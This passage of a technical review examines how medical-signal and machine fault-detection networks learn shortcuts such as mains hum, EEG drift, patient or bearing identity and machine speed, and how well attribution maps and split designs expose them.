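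For each model, Decker and colleagues summarised 200 signals in a single number, the share of the attribution that falls on the expected fault frequencies. The three models detected 96%, 81% and 64% of realistic faults, and their shares on faults that an engineer could detect from the envelope followed the same order. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could use this share to decide which model to examine more closely.

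Comparing groups can reveal patterns that no single map shows. In the Chagas collections, a line at 50 Hz in one patient's frequency map might look like ordinary interference. But if the line appeared at 50 Hz in the average map for negative patients and at 60 Hz in the average map for positive patients, a developer would have good reason to suspect that the model was basing its diagnosis on the frequency of the local power grid.

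Averaging also obscures rare artifacts, since one that affects 2% of recordings contributes only a fiftieth of its usual strength to the average. Selecting only the strongest predictions may leave out the cases where the model is wrong. Aligning by heartbeat blurs anything that does not follow the heart's rhythm, such as a single jump when the patient moves. Wagner and colleagues add that even a combined map shows where the model responded but not what it responded to, which they investigated with tests based on clinical concepts.

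## ECG and EEG models that learned artifacts

To show that a model learned an artifact, researchers have to establish that the artifact predicted the label in the training data and that the model's output depended on it. For the 2025 Chagas contest, there is strong evidence that artifacts predicted the label, but only patchy evidence that individual networks relied on them. The best EEG cases are more conclusive because accuracy collapsed when researchers changed the experiment.

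### The Chagas contest

In October 2026, the contest's organisers, Reyna and colleagues, published a test of their own recordings. They took 200 ECGs from each of the six collections used for training and testing, resampled them to the same rate, and scaled every lead to the same mean and variance, so that neither the sampling rate nor the scale could directly reveal a recording's source. They then used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to identify each recording's collection from the strength of each frequency in the signal. The random forest performed well, although it confused some collections with similar spectra. The most informative frequencies were near 60 and 120 Hz, Brazil's mains frequency and its first overtone.

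Frequencies from 0 to 3 Hz also helped. That band contains baseline drift but also the heart rate, and every patient in the SaMi-Trop collection had heart damage from Chagas disease. Some of the differences between collections may therefore be medical.

The contest's figures show how much a model could gain from this. SaMi-Trop supplied less than half a percent of all training recordings but about a fifth of the positive ones. A model that ranked every SaMi-Trop recording first, then the large CODE-15% collection in random order, would find about 24% of the positives in its top 5%. On the hidden recordings, the same model would find only 5%, the same as random ranking, because the organisers gave each hidden collection the same share of positives, about 2%. They also added a little noise to the hidden recordings, varied the filters and sampling rates at random, and removed the names of the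 sources.

Reyna and colleagues report that few teams addressed differences between the collections that were unrelated to the disease. The winners, Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues, were an exception. In *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer-based ECG Foundation Model* (2025), they suspected that a network could exploit the mains frequency or the original sampling rate. They resampled every recording to 100 samples per second and added artificial hum at around 50 or 60 Hz to a random half of the training examples, so that hum would no longer indicate the country.

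Their network scored 0.490 in cross-validation on the public data, 0.445 on the hidden validation set and 0.323 on the hidden test sets. Between their first and final versions, the hidden validation score rose by 0.050 and the public score by 0.027. They thought hidden confounders might explain the difference. But they had also changed other things, including how they treated unreliable labels, and they did not report the effect of the artificial hum alone. The resampling may already have removed most of the real hum, since a signal with 100 samples per second cannot represent frequencies above 50 Hz.

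The entry by Dong and colleagues shows how hard it is to correct for such data during training. Their positives and negatives came from different collections, so penalising the network for recognising the collection also penalised it for recognising the disease. To avoid this, they split each collection into normal and abnormal ECGs and trained the network on the resulting four classes. But each class still came from a single collection, so predicting the class still meant identifying the collection. The network's average score on the hidden test sets was 0.173.

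The cross-validation score of 0.824 is a poor baseline for measuring the drop. With 1,631 positives among 23,430 recordings, the top 5% could hold at most 72% of the positives. A score of 0.824 is therefore impossible on that data, and it must come from data with a different proportion of positives or from a different calculation.

A lower score on new data does not prove that a model used a shortcut. The median team scored 0.279 on the hidden validation set and 0.275 on test recordings from the same collection, but only 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil, a study of Brazilian civil servants. Most of the infected people in that study had no symptoms, and Reyna and colleagues also mention differences in ECG machines and collection practices.

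Results from an earlier network help separate these explanations. *Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network* (Jidling, Gedon and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.80 on data from the training collections, 0.68 on REDS-II, a study of blood donors, and 0.59 on ELSA-Brasil. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When only patients with heart damage from Chagas disease counted as positive, the AUC rose to 0.82 on REDS-II and 0.77 on ELSA-Brasil. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from infected people whose hearts still looked healthy.

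In their internal test, the network could also have predicted most labels from the collection a recording came from, but it apparently did not make full use of this shortcut. A third of the recordings came from SaMi-Trop, which was 93% positive in the version they used, and the rest came from a general collection with about 2% positives. A network that only identified the collection would have reached an AUC of about 0.96, well above the actual 0.80. The same Brazilian telehealth service had recorded both collections, which may have made them harder to tell apart than recordings from Brazil and Germany.

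The clearest evidence that a model can use the hum comes from Dupont and Povinelli's classifier, whose only feature was the hum. A direct test for a neural network would be to replace the 50 Hz hum in a recording with 60 Hz hum and see whether the Chagas score rises. Neither the winners nor Dong and colleagues reported such a test.

### A check that found no shortcut

Researchers can also test whether the recording equipment predicts the diagnosis before examining the network. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, trained networks to predict heart attacks within 30 days, using ECGs from 44,370 emergency visits for chest pain at eight Swedish hospitals. They then gave a random forest only information about the ECG machine, such as its location, software version and cart number. Its AUC was 0.495,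 no better than guessing.

In this data, a network would therefore have gained nothing from recognising the machine. Patients with and without heart attacks came through the same emergency departments, whereas the Chagas contest took many of its negatives from another continent. The check takes little work and needs no access to the network, but it covers only what the hospital recorded. For example, if nurses attached electrodes differently to patients who looked very ill, the machine's records would not show it.

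The researchers also kept each patient's records in a single set and held out the most recent visits for a separate test. The AUC on those visits was typically about 0.01 to 0.03 lower than on a random sample of patients, so the networks did not depend heavily on conditions that changed during the two years of data collection.

Models' reliance on hospital identity is better documented in medical imaging than in ECG or EEG. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) cites pneumonia networks that could tell which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray. This helped them predict pneumonia because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others. The paper's own ECG example is artificial, since the researchers added the noise themselves.

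### The block-design dispute

The best-known EEG case comes from research on vision. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato and colleagues recorded EEG from six people as they looked at photographs from 40 categories, with 50 photographs per category, each shown for half a second. A recurrent network identified the category from the EEG with about 83% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

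The researchers showed the photographs in each category one after another, in a 25-second block. They split the recordings from every block between the training and test data, so almost every test recording was made within seconds of training recordings with the same label.

That is a problem because EEG signals drift. Electrode contact changes, the skin sweats and the person gets tired, so two recordings made seconds apart resemble each other more than two made ten minutes apart, whatever is on the screen. A network could use the drift to infer when a recording was made, and the time alone would reveal the category.

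Li and colleagues tested this in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2020) by making new recordings, some with the categories in blocks and some with them in random order. Classifiers did well on the block recordings but only about as well as chance on the random-order ones. They then relabelled the random-order recordings as if each stretch of time were a block of one category. Classifiers learned these false labels well, although the photographs within each supposed block had nothing in common.

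Spampinato's team also used EEG features to build a system that classified new photographs. When Li and colleagues replaced those features with random codes, the system worked as well or better, so its performance was not evidence that the EEG features had contributed any information about the photographs.

Members of the original team replied in *Correct Block-Design Experiments Mitigate Temporal Correlation Bias in EEG Classification* (Palazzo and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that slow activity can inflate accuracy in a block design, but estimated the inflation in their own data at only about 8%. They blamed the stronger effect in the new recordings on very long sessions with a single person, which increase drift. They also argued that a block design is better for this kind of classification.

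Some of the critics then ran an experiment with 20 times as many photographs per category as the original. For *Object Classification from Randomized EEG Trials* (2021), Ahmed and colleagues showed one person 1,000 photographs from each of the 40 categories in random order. Accuracy was only slightly above chance, although the difference was statistically significant.

The reply's objection about session length is reasonable. Drift varies between recordings, so the collapse in accuracy on Li's data does not show how much of the original 83% came from drift. The original recordings cannot show this either, because each category was recorded in a separate block of time. The larger experiment suggests that EEG contains some information about what a person is looking at, but far too little to support 83% accuracy from single half-second recordings. That experiment involved only one person, so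 others might give somewhat better results.

Heat maps did not help uncover the problem. The original team had used the recordings to study which brain areas respond to which visual features, and Ahmed and colleagues objected that this analysis had the same flaw. A map of a drifting signal could easily highlight electrodes over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, because those electrodes drift too.

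### Segments from the same patient

Diagnostic EEG studies have a similar problem if they split recording segments randomly between training and test sets, because the network can then identify the person instead of the disease. If each person contributes 100 segments and 80% go into the training set, practically every test segment comes from someone who is also in the training set.

Brookshire and colleagues measured the effect in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning Studies of Translational EEG* (2024). They trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease, dividing the data either randomly by segment or by person. Accuracy was almost perfect when one person's segments could be in both the training and test sets, and close to chance when they were all in the same set. Dividing by segment also greatly inflated the results for a second task, classifying epileptic seizures. Most of the medical deep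 learning studies of EEG that they surveyed had divided the data by segment.

An expert looking at heat maps might not notice this error. People's normal brain rhythms differ in frequency and strength, so a network can recognise a person from genuine brain activity. The map would then highlight a real rhythm at a sensible place on the scalp, and a neurologist might well approve it.

*Deep learning approaches for EEG-based healthcare applications* (Lyu, 2026) reviews 275 studies but deliberately leaves out how they divided their data and prevented leakage, so readers cannot tell which of the reported accuracies would hold for new patients.

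### Muscle activity and early relevance maps

Muscles in the face and scalp produce much stronger voltages than the brain. According to Lyu, researchers commonly keep only frequencies between about 0.5 and 40 Hz, but this filter cannot completely remove signals from muscle activity and eye movements because their frequencies overlap with the brain's.

In *Analysis of EEG Signals and Facial Expressions for Continuous Emotion Detection* (2016), Soleymani and colleagues recorded the faces and EEGs of people watching emotional videos. They trained models, including recurrent networks, to estimate how positive or negative the viewer's emotion was from moment to moment. Most of the useful information in the EEG came from facial muscles. The models were partly detecting smiles and frowns through electrodes on the scalp, and a camera did that better. The EEG still added some information to what the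 face showed.

They could establish this because they had recorded the faces separately on video. With EEG data alone, the accuracy would have been the same, and researchers might have attributed it to brain activity.

In *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (2016), Sturm and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to produce heat maps for EEG networks that recognised which movement a person was imagining. The networks were about as accurate as an established linear method, and their maps resembled the scalp patterns that this method produces. The maps also showed which moments mattered in a single attempt, whereas the linear method gives one pattern for each type of movement.

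Sturm and colleagues described the patterns as neurophysiologically plausible. That was a reasonable first result for a new method, but it does not show that the networks' outputs were unaffected by signals from muscles and eyes. If a cue on the left of the screen tells people to imagine moving the left hand, they may also glance left, and the eye movement would then predict the label.

Later work tested more directly what networks respond to. In *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Networks for EEG Decoding and Visualization* (2017), Schirrmeister and colleagues changed the strength of individual frequencies in the input and recorded how the output changed. Their networks used several frequency bands known to change with movement. One of them, high gamma, lies above about 50 Hz, where muscle activity is also strong, so this test cannot fully separate brain signals from muscle signals.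 Splitting the EEG into separate sources first, as Kechris and colleagues did for their seizure detector, goes further, provided that the split isolates the muscle signals.

### Artifacts that carry medical information

The Chagas contest also revealed an artifact that is medically informative. Reyna and colleagues used an existing ECG network to score each recording for 150 findings, such as a slow heart rhythm. They trained a second model to predict Chagas disease from those scores and calculated Shapley values for it. In all three hidden collections, the most influential findings included signs of a pacemaker, a very slow heartbeat and several kinds of delayed conduction.

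A pacemaker leaves sharp spikes in the ECG that come from the device, not the heart. But doctors implant pacemakers because the heart's own conduction has failed, and Chagas disease often causes that failure. The spikes, unlike mains hum, should therefore help predict the disease in a new Brazilian hospital too.

Whether a model should use pacemakers as evidence of infection depends on its purpose. If a health service wants to know which of its heart patients to test for the parasite, a pacemaker is a good reason to test someone. If it wants to find infected people before their hearts are damaged, a model that relies on pacemakers will mostly find patients who already see a cardiologist. The developer can check for this reliance by recalculating the model's score without patients with pacemakers.

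The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with photographs of birds. A watery background is misleading if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their bodies, but relevant if it is to classify birds by habitat. Nobody can tell from the signal alone whether a feature is a shortcut, so developers have to state the intended use first.

Like the feature list of Menadjiev and colleagues, the Shapley analysis could describe what the model used only in medical terms. If mains hum had raised the score for some abnormality, the analysis would have credited the abnormality. It therefore agrees with cardiology partly because all its terms were medical.

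Age is another borderline case. The networks that Nyström and colleagues trained to estimate age from an ECG were typically off by about seven years. Age predicts heart attacks well. Among patients with chest pain, 9.8% of those over 74 had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 0.8% of those under 46. A network that only estimated the patient's age would therefore look useful for predicting heart attacks, although the hospital already knows the patient's date of birth.

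Nyström and colleagues had to consider this because they first trained their networks to predict age and sex, which improved the later predictions of heart attacks. They combined each network's output with the patient's actual age and sex in a simple statistical model. For one network, the AUC was 0.850 with the age training and 0.814 without it, so the training had taught the network something about ECGs beyond how to guess a patient's age.

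Removing a suspicious feature can also do harm. Pahde and colleagues warn that an artifact may overlap with relevant parts of the signal, or that a network may represent the two together, so that suppressing the artifact also damages the relevant signal. For example, the 45 Hz filter that Dong and colleagues applied removes mains hum, but also some of the fine detail in the QRS complex, which contains frequencies well above 45 Hz. A drop in accuracy after such filtering could mean that the model had relied on hum, or that it had lost real signs of disease.

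### What case reports can show

A well-controlled case proves that an error is possible and shows how it arises. The block-design experiments, for instance, show why every EEG researcher should randomise the order of the stimuli. But cases cannot show how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many models researchers checked without finding one. Estimating their frequency would require applying the same test to a representative sample of models. The survey by Brookshire and colleagues comes closest. It counts how many studies divided their data in a risky way, but does not measure how much each study's accuracy would fall with a proper division.

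Published cases also probably make attribution maps look more useful than they are. A map that matches the textbook reassures readers, and one that exposes an artifact demonstrates the method well, but a map that nobody can interpret is hard to publish. Wagner and colleagues note that ECG papers mostly use attribution maps to discuss whether a network agrees with expert knowledge, and rarely explain the choice of method.

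The choice of examples can add to this bias. Jidling and colleagues had a cardiologist inspect Grad-CAM maps for 20 infected patients, chosen because the network had identified them correctly with the highest confidence. The sample can suggest what the network does when it is right, but it leaves out false alarms and missed cases, where a shortcut might be easier to spot.

Researchers found the mains hum by examining the data, the drift by changing the order of the photographs, the leakage by splitting the data differently, and the muscle activity by filming people's faces. Attribution maps did raise the suspicion about the heartbeat network of Vielhaben and colleagues, but no experiment has yet confirmed it. Companies may have found further cases with such maps and corrected their models before release, but they have little reason to publish these cases.

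## Fault detection models that learned recording conditions

A fault detection network can learn to recognise an individual bearing instead of its damage, just as an EEG network can learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease. The best evidence comes from public bearing datasets recorded on laboratory test rigs. On some of them, a network scores perfectly on bearings from its training data but little better than chance on other bearings.

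### Telling identical faults apart

Paderborn University in Germany published vibration recordings of 32 bearings. Six were undamaged, 12 had artificial damage, and 14 had worn out in accelerated lifetime tests. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) compared common types of neural network on this dataset and six others. To illustrate how hard the results are to interpret, they picked three pairs of Paderborn bearings. The two bearings in each pair had the same fault pattern and ran under the same working condition. A network that had learned only the type of fault could not have told them apart, yet the networks did so with high accuracy.

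The accuracies for these pairs appear only in a chart, but the main benchmark allows a similar check. In that benchmark, each of 13 damaged Paderborn bearings formed its own class, and all ran at the same speed and load. Two of them, KA04 and KA22, have identical descriptions, which list a single fatigue pit in the outer ring at the lowest damage level. A network that classified the other 11 perfectly but guessed between these two would average about 92%. The best networks exceeded 95%, so they must have used some difference that the descriptions leave out.

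That difference could be in the damage itself, since a damage level covers a range of sizes and pits vary in shape. It could also be in the rest of the bearing, how it sat in the rig, or the background noise on the day of the recording. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but none of them would help a network find the same fault in another bearing.

There is one hint that the networks relied partly on recording conditions. Zhao and colleagues first assigned short stretches of signal to training and test data at random. When they instead trained on the first 80% of each signal and tested on the last 20%, accuracy on the Paderborn data fell sharply. The bearings and their damage were the same in both parts, so the networks had presumably relied on something that changed during the recordings.

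### The Case Western recordings

The most widely used bearing dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University. Researchers made pits 0.007 to 0.028 inches across (0.2 to 0.7 mm) in the bearings of a motor rig and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. They used a different physical bearing for each combination of fault type, pit size and position on the motor.

The Case Western task in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues had ten classes, one healthy and nine damaged, each recorded from a single setup under a single load. They cut the signals into about 1,300 windows of 85 milliseconds and assigned these randomly to training and test sets, so almost every test window was close in time to training windows from the same recording. Some networks reached 100% accuracy. Splitting by time instead made little difference, because the same bearings still appeared in both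 sets. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the dataset was too easy for comparing methods.

Diagnosing bearing faults is much harder when the test bearings were not used in training. Several re-analyses found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% under stricter splits between training and test data. But moving some bearings to the test set also leaves fewer for training, which could lower accuracy by itself. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis* by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings.

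For Case Western, each network was trained on only three recordings, one with a damaged inner ring, one with a damaged outer ring and one with a damaged ball. The table gives the AUC averaged over the fault types, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It covers networks given the raw signal and, for Paderborn, also networks given the spectrum of the signal's envelope.

| Test recordings | Case Western, raw signal | Paderborn, raw signal | Paderborn, envelope spectrum |
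|---|---|---|---|
| Last part of the training recordings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Repeat recordings of the training bearings | Not tested | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Training bearings under another operating condition | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Bearings not used in training | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The third row shows that a network trained on one recording per fault in the Case Western data recognised the same bearings perfectly at every other load. Changing the load was therefore no test on this data, although many researchers consider it a demanding one.

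Vieira and colleagues also took the 15 internal features that one of these networks weighted most heavily for each fault type and compared their values across recordings. The values were similar for recordings of the same bearing at all loads, but often differed between bearings with the same fault. On new bearings, this network had an AUC of 0.95 for inner ring faults but only 0.54 for outer ring faults, so it had learned almost nothing about outer ring faults that applied beyond the training bearings. The comparison supports the explanation that the network had memorised bearings, but testing on new bearings had already revealed the problem.

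The Case Western rig had only one fully healthy configuration, and *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that splitting that configuration's recordings between training and testing always causes leakage. Vieira and colleagues instead used the undamaged bearing at the opposite end of the motor from each damaged one, which gave them two healthy bearings, one for training and one for testing.

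With this arrangement and carefully tuned models, their best AUC on the Case Western data was 0.85, from a random forest using measurements that engineers had chosen, such as vibration strength at the fault frequencies. The best neural network reached 0.75. Even the random forest, if set to detect 90% of faults, would wrongly report an inner ring fault in 27% of the signals without one, and an outer ring fault in 42% of those without one.

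### How common the error is

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested models on the same bearing dataset. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, usually load, and one did not explain its split. None clearly kept all the data from each bearing in a single set, and all reported results of 94% or higher. The sample is not fully representative, because ten of the papers were selected at random from one journal and the rest came from elsewhere, but older surveys found similar problems. One found that 40 of 41 studies using the Case Western data were open to this kind of bias, and another found that only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 split their data rigorously.

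The original Paderborn paper, however, reported 98.3% accuracy, apparently with separate bearings for training and testing, and two later studies with similar splits also did well. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results and do not explain the difference. It may be possible to do much better on new Paderborn bearings than their networks did. Scores from leaky splits would still be unreliable, because the same network scored 0.99 with a leaky split and 0.54 on new bearings.

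Leakage can also lead a company to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues showed this with simulated bearings, each with three features that indicated damage and one that identified the bearing. No model could exceed 90.3% accuracy using the damage features alone. When the test data came from the training bearings, a logistic regression exceeded that limit and looked better than a small decision tree. On new bearings the tree was better, as long as the training data included at least four bearings. Similarly, in the real Paderborn data, the envelope spectrum was far more useful than the raw signal on new bearings, but this advantage almost disappeared when the test bearings also appeared in the training data.

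### Why test rigs invite it

A test rig can produce many recordings from very few parts. In their main Paderborn experiments, Vieira and colleagues trained on 880 recordings from only 11 bearings. A network that memorised each bearing's signature would classify all 880 recordings correctly.

On most rigs, each bearing also has only one label. Someone mounts a damaged bearing, records it at several speeds and loads, and removes it. Anything peculiar to that installation, such as a slight misalignment or a loose sensor, appears only with that label. Repeating the recording 20 times, as the Paderborn team did for each operating condition, makes the dataset larger without weakening the link between installation and label. Vieira and colleagues confirmed the importance of variety by changing the number of training bearings while keeping the amount of training the same. More bearings gave better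 results on new ones in every dataset they tried.

A dataset from the University of Ottawa has a better design. The researchers recorded each of its 20 bearings when healthy, then with slight damage, then with severe damage, so a model can't tell whether a bearing is damaged just by recognising it. In the fixed-network comparison, the AUC on new Ottawa bearings was 0.87 with the raw signal, much higher than on the other two datasets. The design may not be the only reason, because every Ottawa recording used the same speed and load, which makes the task easier.

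Using different bearings for training and testing does not remove a condition that all the damaged ones share, as with the mains hum in the Chagas data. The Paderborn data may contain such a condition. The undamaged bearings had run for 1 to 50 hours before the test, while the naturally damaged ones came from lifetime tests meant to wear them out. A network could partly be detecting general wear, and testing it on other bearings from the same rig would not reveal this.

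### A change of motor speed

A network can also depend on a recording condition that never predicted the label. Decker and colleagues trained their three networks on healthy and damaged Paderborn bearings, all turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They tested the networks on naturally damaged bearings at 900 revolutions per minute. The networks detected 58%, 52% and 46% of the faults, compared with 96%, 81% and 64% at the original speed.

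This may be because the frequency of the impacts from a fault changes with speed. In the bearing described earlier, a pit in the outer ring causes 90 impacts per second at the higher speed and 54 at the lower one. An engineer would recalculate the frequency, but training at one speed doesn't show a network how frequency depends on speed. A simple rule that measured the vibration at the recalculated frequencies still found 84% of the faults at the lower speed. But about a third of its alarms were false, and Decker and colleagues had tuned its threshold on the test data.

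Two of the networks raised almost no false alarms at the new speed, so a maintenance team that checked only the alarms would have judged them excellent. The low rate may be partly due to memorisation, because the dataset has only six undamaged bearings and the same ones may have been used for both training and testing.

### The sheet metal press

In the sheet metal case, machine speed did predict the label. For *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) recorded an industrial press that forms parts from a steel strip. A sensor above the punch measured the force during each stroke, and a convolutional network classified the part as defective or not from the force curve. To produce defects, the researchers changed the stiffness of the springs that hold the sheet down, which made the parts tear.

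The press ran at six speeds, from 80 to 225 strokes per minute. Speed did not affect the quality of the parts, but it changed the friction and the impact of the plate that holds the sheet, and so altered the force curve. Speed was not an input to the network, but the network could infer it from the force curve, which also contained the signs of a defect.

Kraus and colleagues chose the training data so that all the good parts came from the three lowest speeds and all the defective ones from the three highest. In the test data it was the other way round. A network that relied only on speed would have classified every test stroke wrongly. The actual network averaged 66% over five training runs, so it had learned something about defects too, but it often misclassified strokes because of their speed. Another network, trained on good and defective parts made at the same speeds, reached 95%, although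 on a different selection of test strokes.

To correct the network, an expert marked four stretches of the force curve that vary with speed, about a quarter of its length. Kraus and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty for any attribution in the marked stretches:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\big(a_t(x)\,e_t(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $D$ is the number of recordings, and $e_t(x)$ is the attribution at point $t$ of recording $x$, calculated with a variant of integrated gradients. The mask $a_t(x)$ is 1 where the expert marked the curve and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second penalty.

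The original network's heat maps concentrated on the two middle stretches, where the punch starts and finishes shaping the metal. Penalising those two stretches raised test accuracy to 78%. New heat maps showed the network was still using unsuitable parts of the curve, and penalising all four stretches raised accuracy to 82%. The higher accuracy is better evidence of a real correction than the cleaner heat maps, because the training penalised the heat maps directly.

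The corrected network still fell well short of 95%, possibly because the marked stretches also contain signs of tearing, which the penalty discouraged the network from using. Collecting good and defective parts at every speed is probably a better remedy if the factory can do it. The correction is more useful where defects are rare and come from only a few production runs.

An expert can improve a model by marking the artifact in only some of the recordings. In a test on a public machine fault dataset, Kraus and colleagues planted an artifact that reduced a network's accuracy from 99% to 74%. Marking the artifact in 5% of the recordings raised accuracy to 88%, and marking it in all of them raised it to 93%. But the researchers knew exactly where the artifact was, and an engineer in a factory would not.

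Kraus and colleagues created this error deliberately rather than finding it in production. They knew from physics that speed would change the force curve, and they arranged the data to be misleading. The heat maps helped them see that their first correction was incomplete. The experiment did not test whether an engineer who did not suspect speed would have noticed the problem from the maps.

### From rigs to factories

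Little has been published on such errors in operating plants. Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues observe in *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, a paper from the bearing manufacturer SKF, that neural networks classify faults very well on controlled laboratory data, but that little is known about how they perform under more realistic conditions.

Splitting training and test data properly is harder in a factory. Vieira and colleagues note that companies usually organise their data by sensor position and may not record which bearing was installed at the time. They suggest testing a model on sensors that supplied no training data. Because a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, holding out whole groups of nearby sensors, or entire machines, is safer.

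Maintenance routines could also create a shortcut. If mechanics reattach the sensor whenever they replace a worn bearing, all the recordings labelled "worn" come from the old mounting and all those labelled "healthy" from the new one. A network could then learn to detect a freshly attached sensor. If mechanics follow the same routine on every machine, the network would also score well on machines it was not trained on. Engineers could detect the error by reattaching a few sensors without replacing the bearings and checking whether the fault score drops.

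## Tests of attributions against known answers

An attribution map can expose a shortcut only if it is faithful to the model. Nobody knows what an ordinary ECG network bases its output on, so researchers test maps in cases where they know at least part of the right answer. Some methods pass most tests, while others produce much the same map even after researchers erase everything the network learned. A method that does best on one test may fail another.

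### How the tests work

In the simplest test, a researcher computes an attribution map, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. The second map should look very different, because randomizing the weights removes what the network learned in training. A related test uses a second network, trained on the same heart recordings with shuffled labels. If the maps for both networks mark the same places, the maps do not show what the first network learned about the disease.

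*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that always marked the wrong wave would pass if its map changed with the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that methods can also fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. The original tests, on images, used the size of each attribution but not its sign. Suppose a method multiplies the gradient by the input, and the QRS complex is 20 times as large as the signal between beats. With random weights the gradients are noise, but the attributions on the QRS complex are still about 20 times as large as those around it. If the software colours the map by size alone, the QRS complexes will stand out whatever the network does.

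Deletion tests compare the attribution map with the model's behaviour. The researcher removes the parts of the signal with the highest attributions first and records how fast the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds those parts back. However, an ECG with flat gaps is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall just because the recording is strange. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes training a new network on the altered recordings as a remedy. But the result then applies to the new network, which may have learned to use whatever was left.

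A researcher can also add an artifact only to the recordings with one label, train a network on the full dataset, and confirm by experiment that the network relies on the artifact. A good attribution map should then mark the artifact. Simulated signals give more control because the researcher decides which parts contain information.

All these designs test faithfulness, though none does so perfectly. Comparing maps with experts' marks tests only plausibility.

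### Twelve methods on the same ECGs

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues ran the largest of these ECG tests in *Signal or noise?* (2026). They applied 12 attribution methods to convolutional networks trained on 873,710 ECGs in nine diagnostic classes. Each ECG was a median beat, which software produces by aligning the heartbeats in a recording and taking the median at each point. The networks achieved an AUC above 0.95 on every task.

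The first experiment compared the different methods' maps with each other. The maps correlated poorly, and the correlations varied widely. Some disagreement is normal, because methods with different baselines measure slightly different things. But a doctor who sees only one map cannot tell that another method would have marked a different wave.

The second experiment compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods, the maps from different networks had a mean correlation between 0.41 and 0.65, so they shared roughly 17% to 42% of their variation. The differences may come from the networks rather than the methods, since two equally accurate networks may rely on different signs of the same disease, such as the width of the QRS complex in one and the shape of the T wave in the other. Even so, if a manufacturer retrained its network, doctors could see a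 different map for the same patient and diagnosis.

The third experiment randomised the network's weights. The correlation with the original maps fell quickly, as it should, but for some methods it did not reach zero. The fourth experiment altered the input, and the methods differed in how well they identified the features that mattered to the network's performance.

Arends and colleagues conclude that the methods have limited reliability and that users should support them with task-specific checks. They suggest that clinicians may benefit more from interpretable models, or from explanations that show which changes to an ECG would alter the output.

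The study used median beats. Taking the median removes the rhythm altogether and largely cancels mains hum, which is not synchronised with the heartbeat. The results therefore don't show whether any of the 12 methods would have exposed the hum in the Chagas recordings.

### More favourable results

Wagner and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained networks to estimate the amplitude of a wave, so a correct attribution had to highlight that wave. Saliency maps, which use only the gradient, passed this test, but Grad-CAM, which produces coarser maps, failed.

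For diagnoses, the combined maps described earlier agreed with cardiologists' rules. The researchers suggest that such analyses could help certify ECG models.

Averaging may explain much of the difference from the results of Arends and colleagues. If two maps of the same kind correlate at only 0.5 because each contains independent noise, two averages, each of 100 such maps, would correlate at 0.99. This helps a developer studying a whole dataset but not a doctor looking at one patient. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that every map shares, such as a method's consistent bias towards large waves. Agreement with cardiologists' rules is still a test of plausibility, however many patients it covers.

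The results of a deletion test in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* also look favourable. Removing the 20% of the signal with the highest attributions reduced the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random 20%. Adding back 30% of the key features restored 91.3% of the original confidence.

Random deletion is a weak baseline, however. On average, 61.4% of the attribution fell on the QRS complex, and deleting the QRS complexes would probably damage any ECG network's output. A harder test would compare the attribution map with a fixed rule that deletes the QRS complexes first, regardless of the network. If the map did no better than that rule, it would have revealed nothing specific to this network.

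The choice of test can reverse the ranking of methods. Grad-CAM failed the amplitude test, but in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) it beat ten other methods by a large margin. Two of the three scores in that comparison are higher when a map marks the expected part of the recording. A coarse map can score well on these when that part is a whole abnormal heartbeat, yet be useless for finding one wave in one lead.

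Some features have no single location for an attribution map to mark. *Benchmarking neural networks for detection of arrhythmias with 12-lead ECGs* used expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps captured short, important sections such as the QRS complex, but often failed to show the importance of the heart rate or the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. Both depend on the time between waves, so a network can use them without relying strongly on any single sample.

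### Agreement with cardiologists' marks

CineECG converts a 12-lead ECG into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attributions match experts' marks better in this format. Two experts examined 20 cases, half normal, without seeing the recorded diagnosis or the network's output, and marked which moments in the heartbeat mattered.

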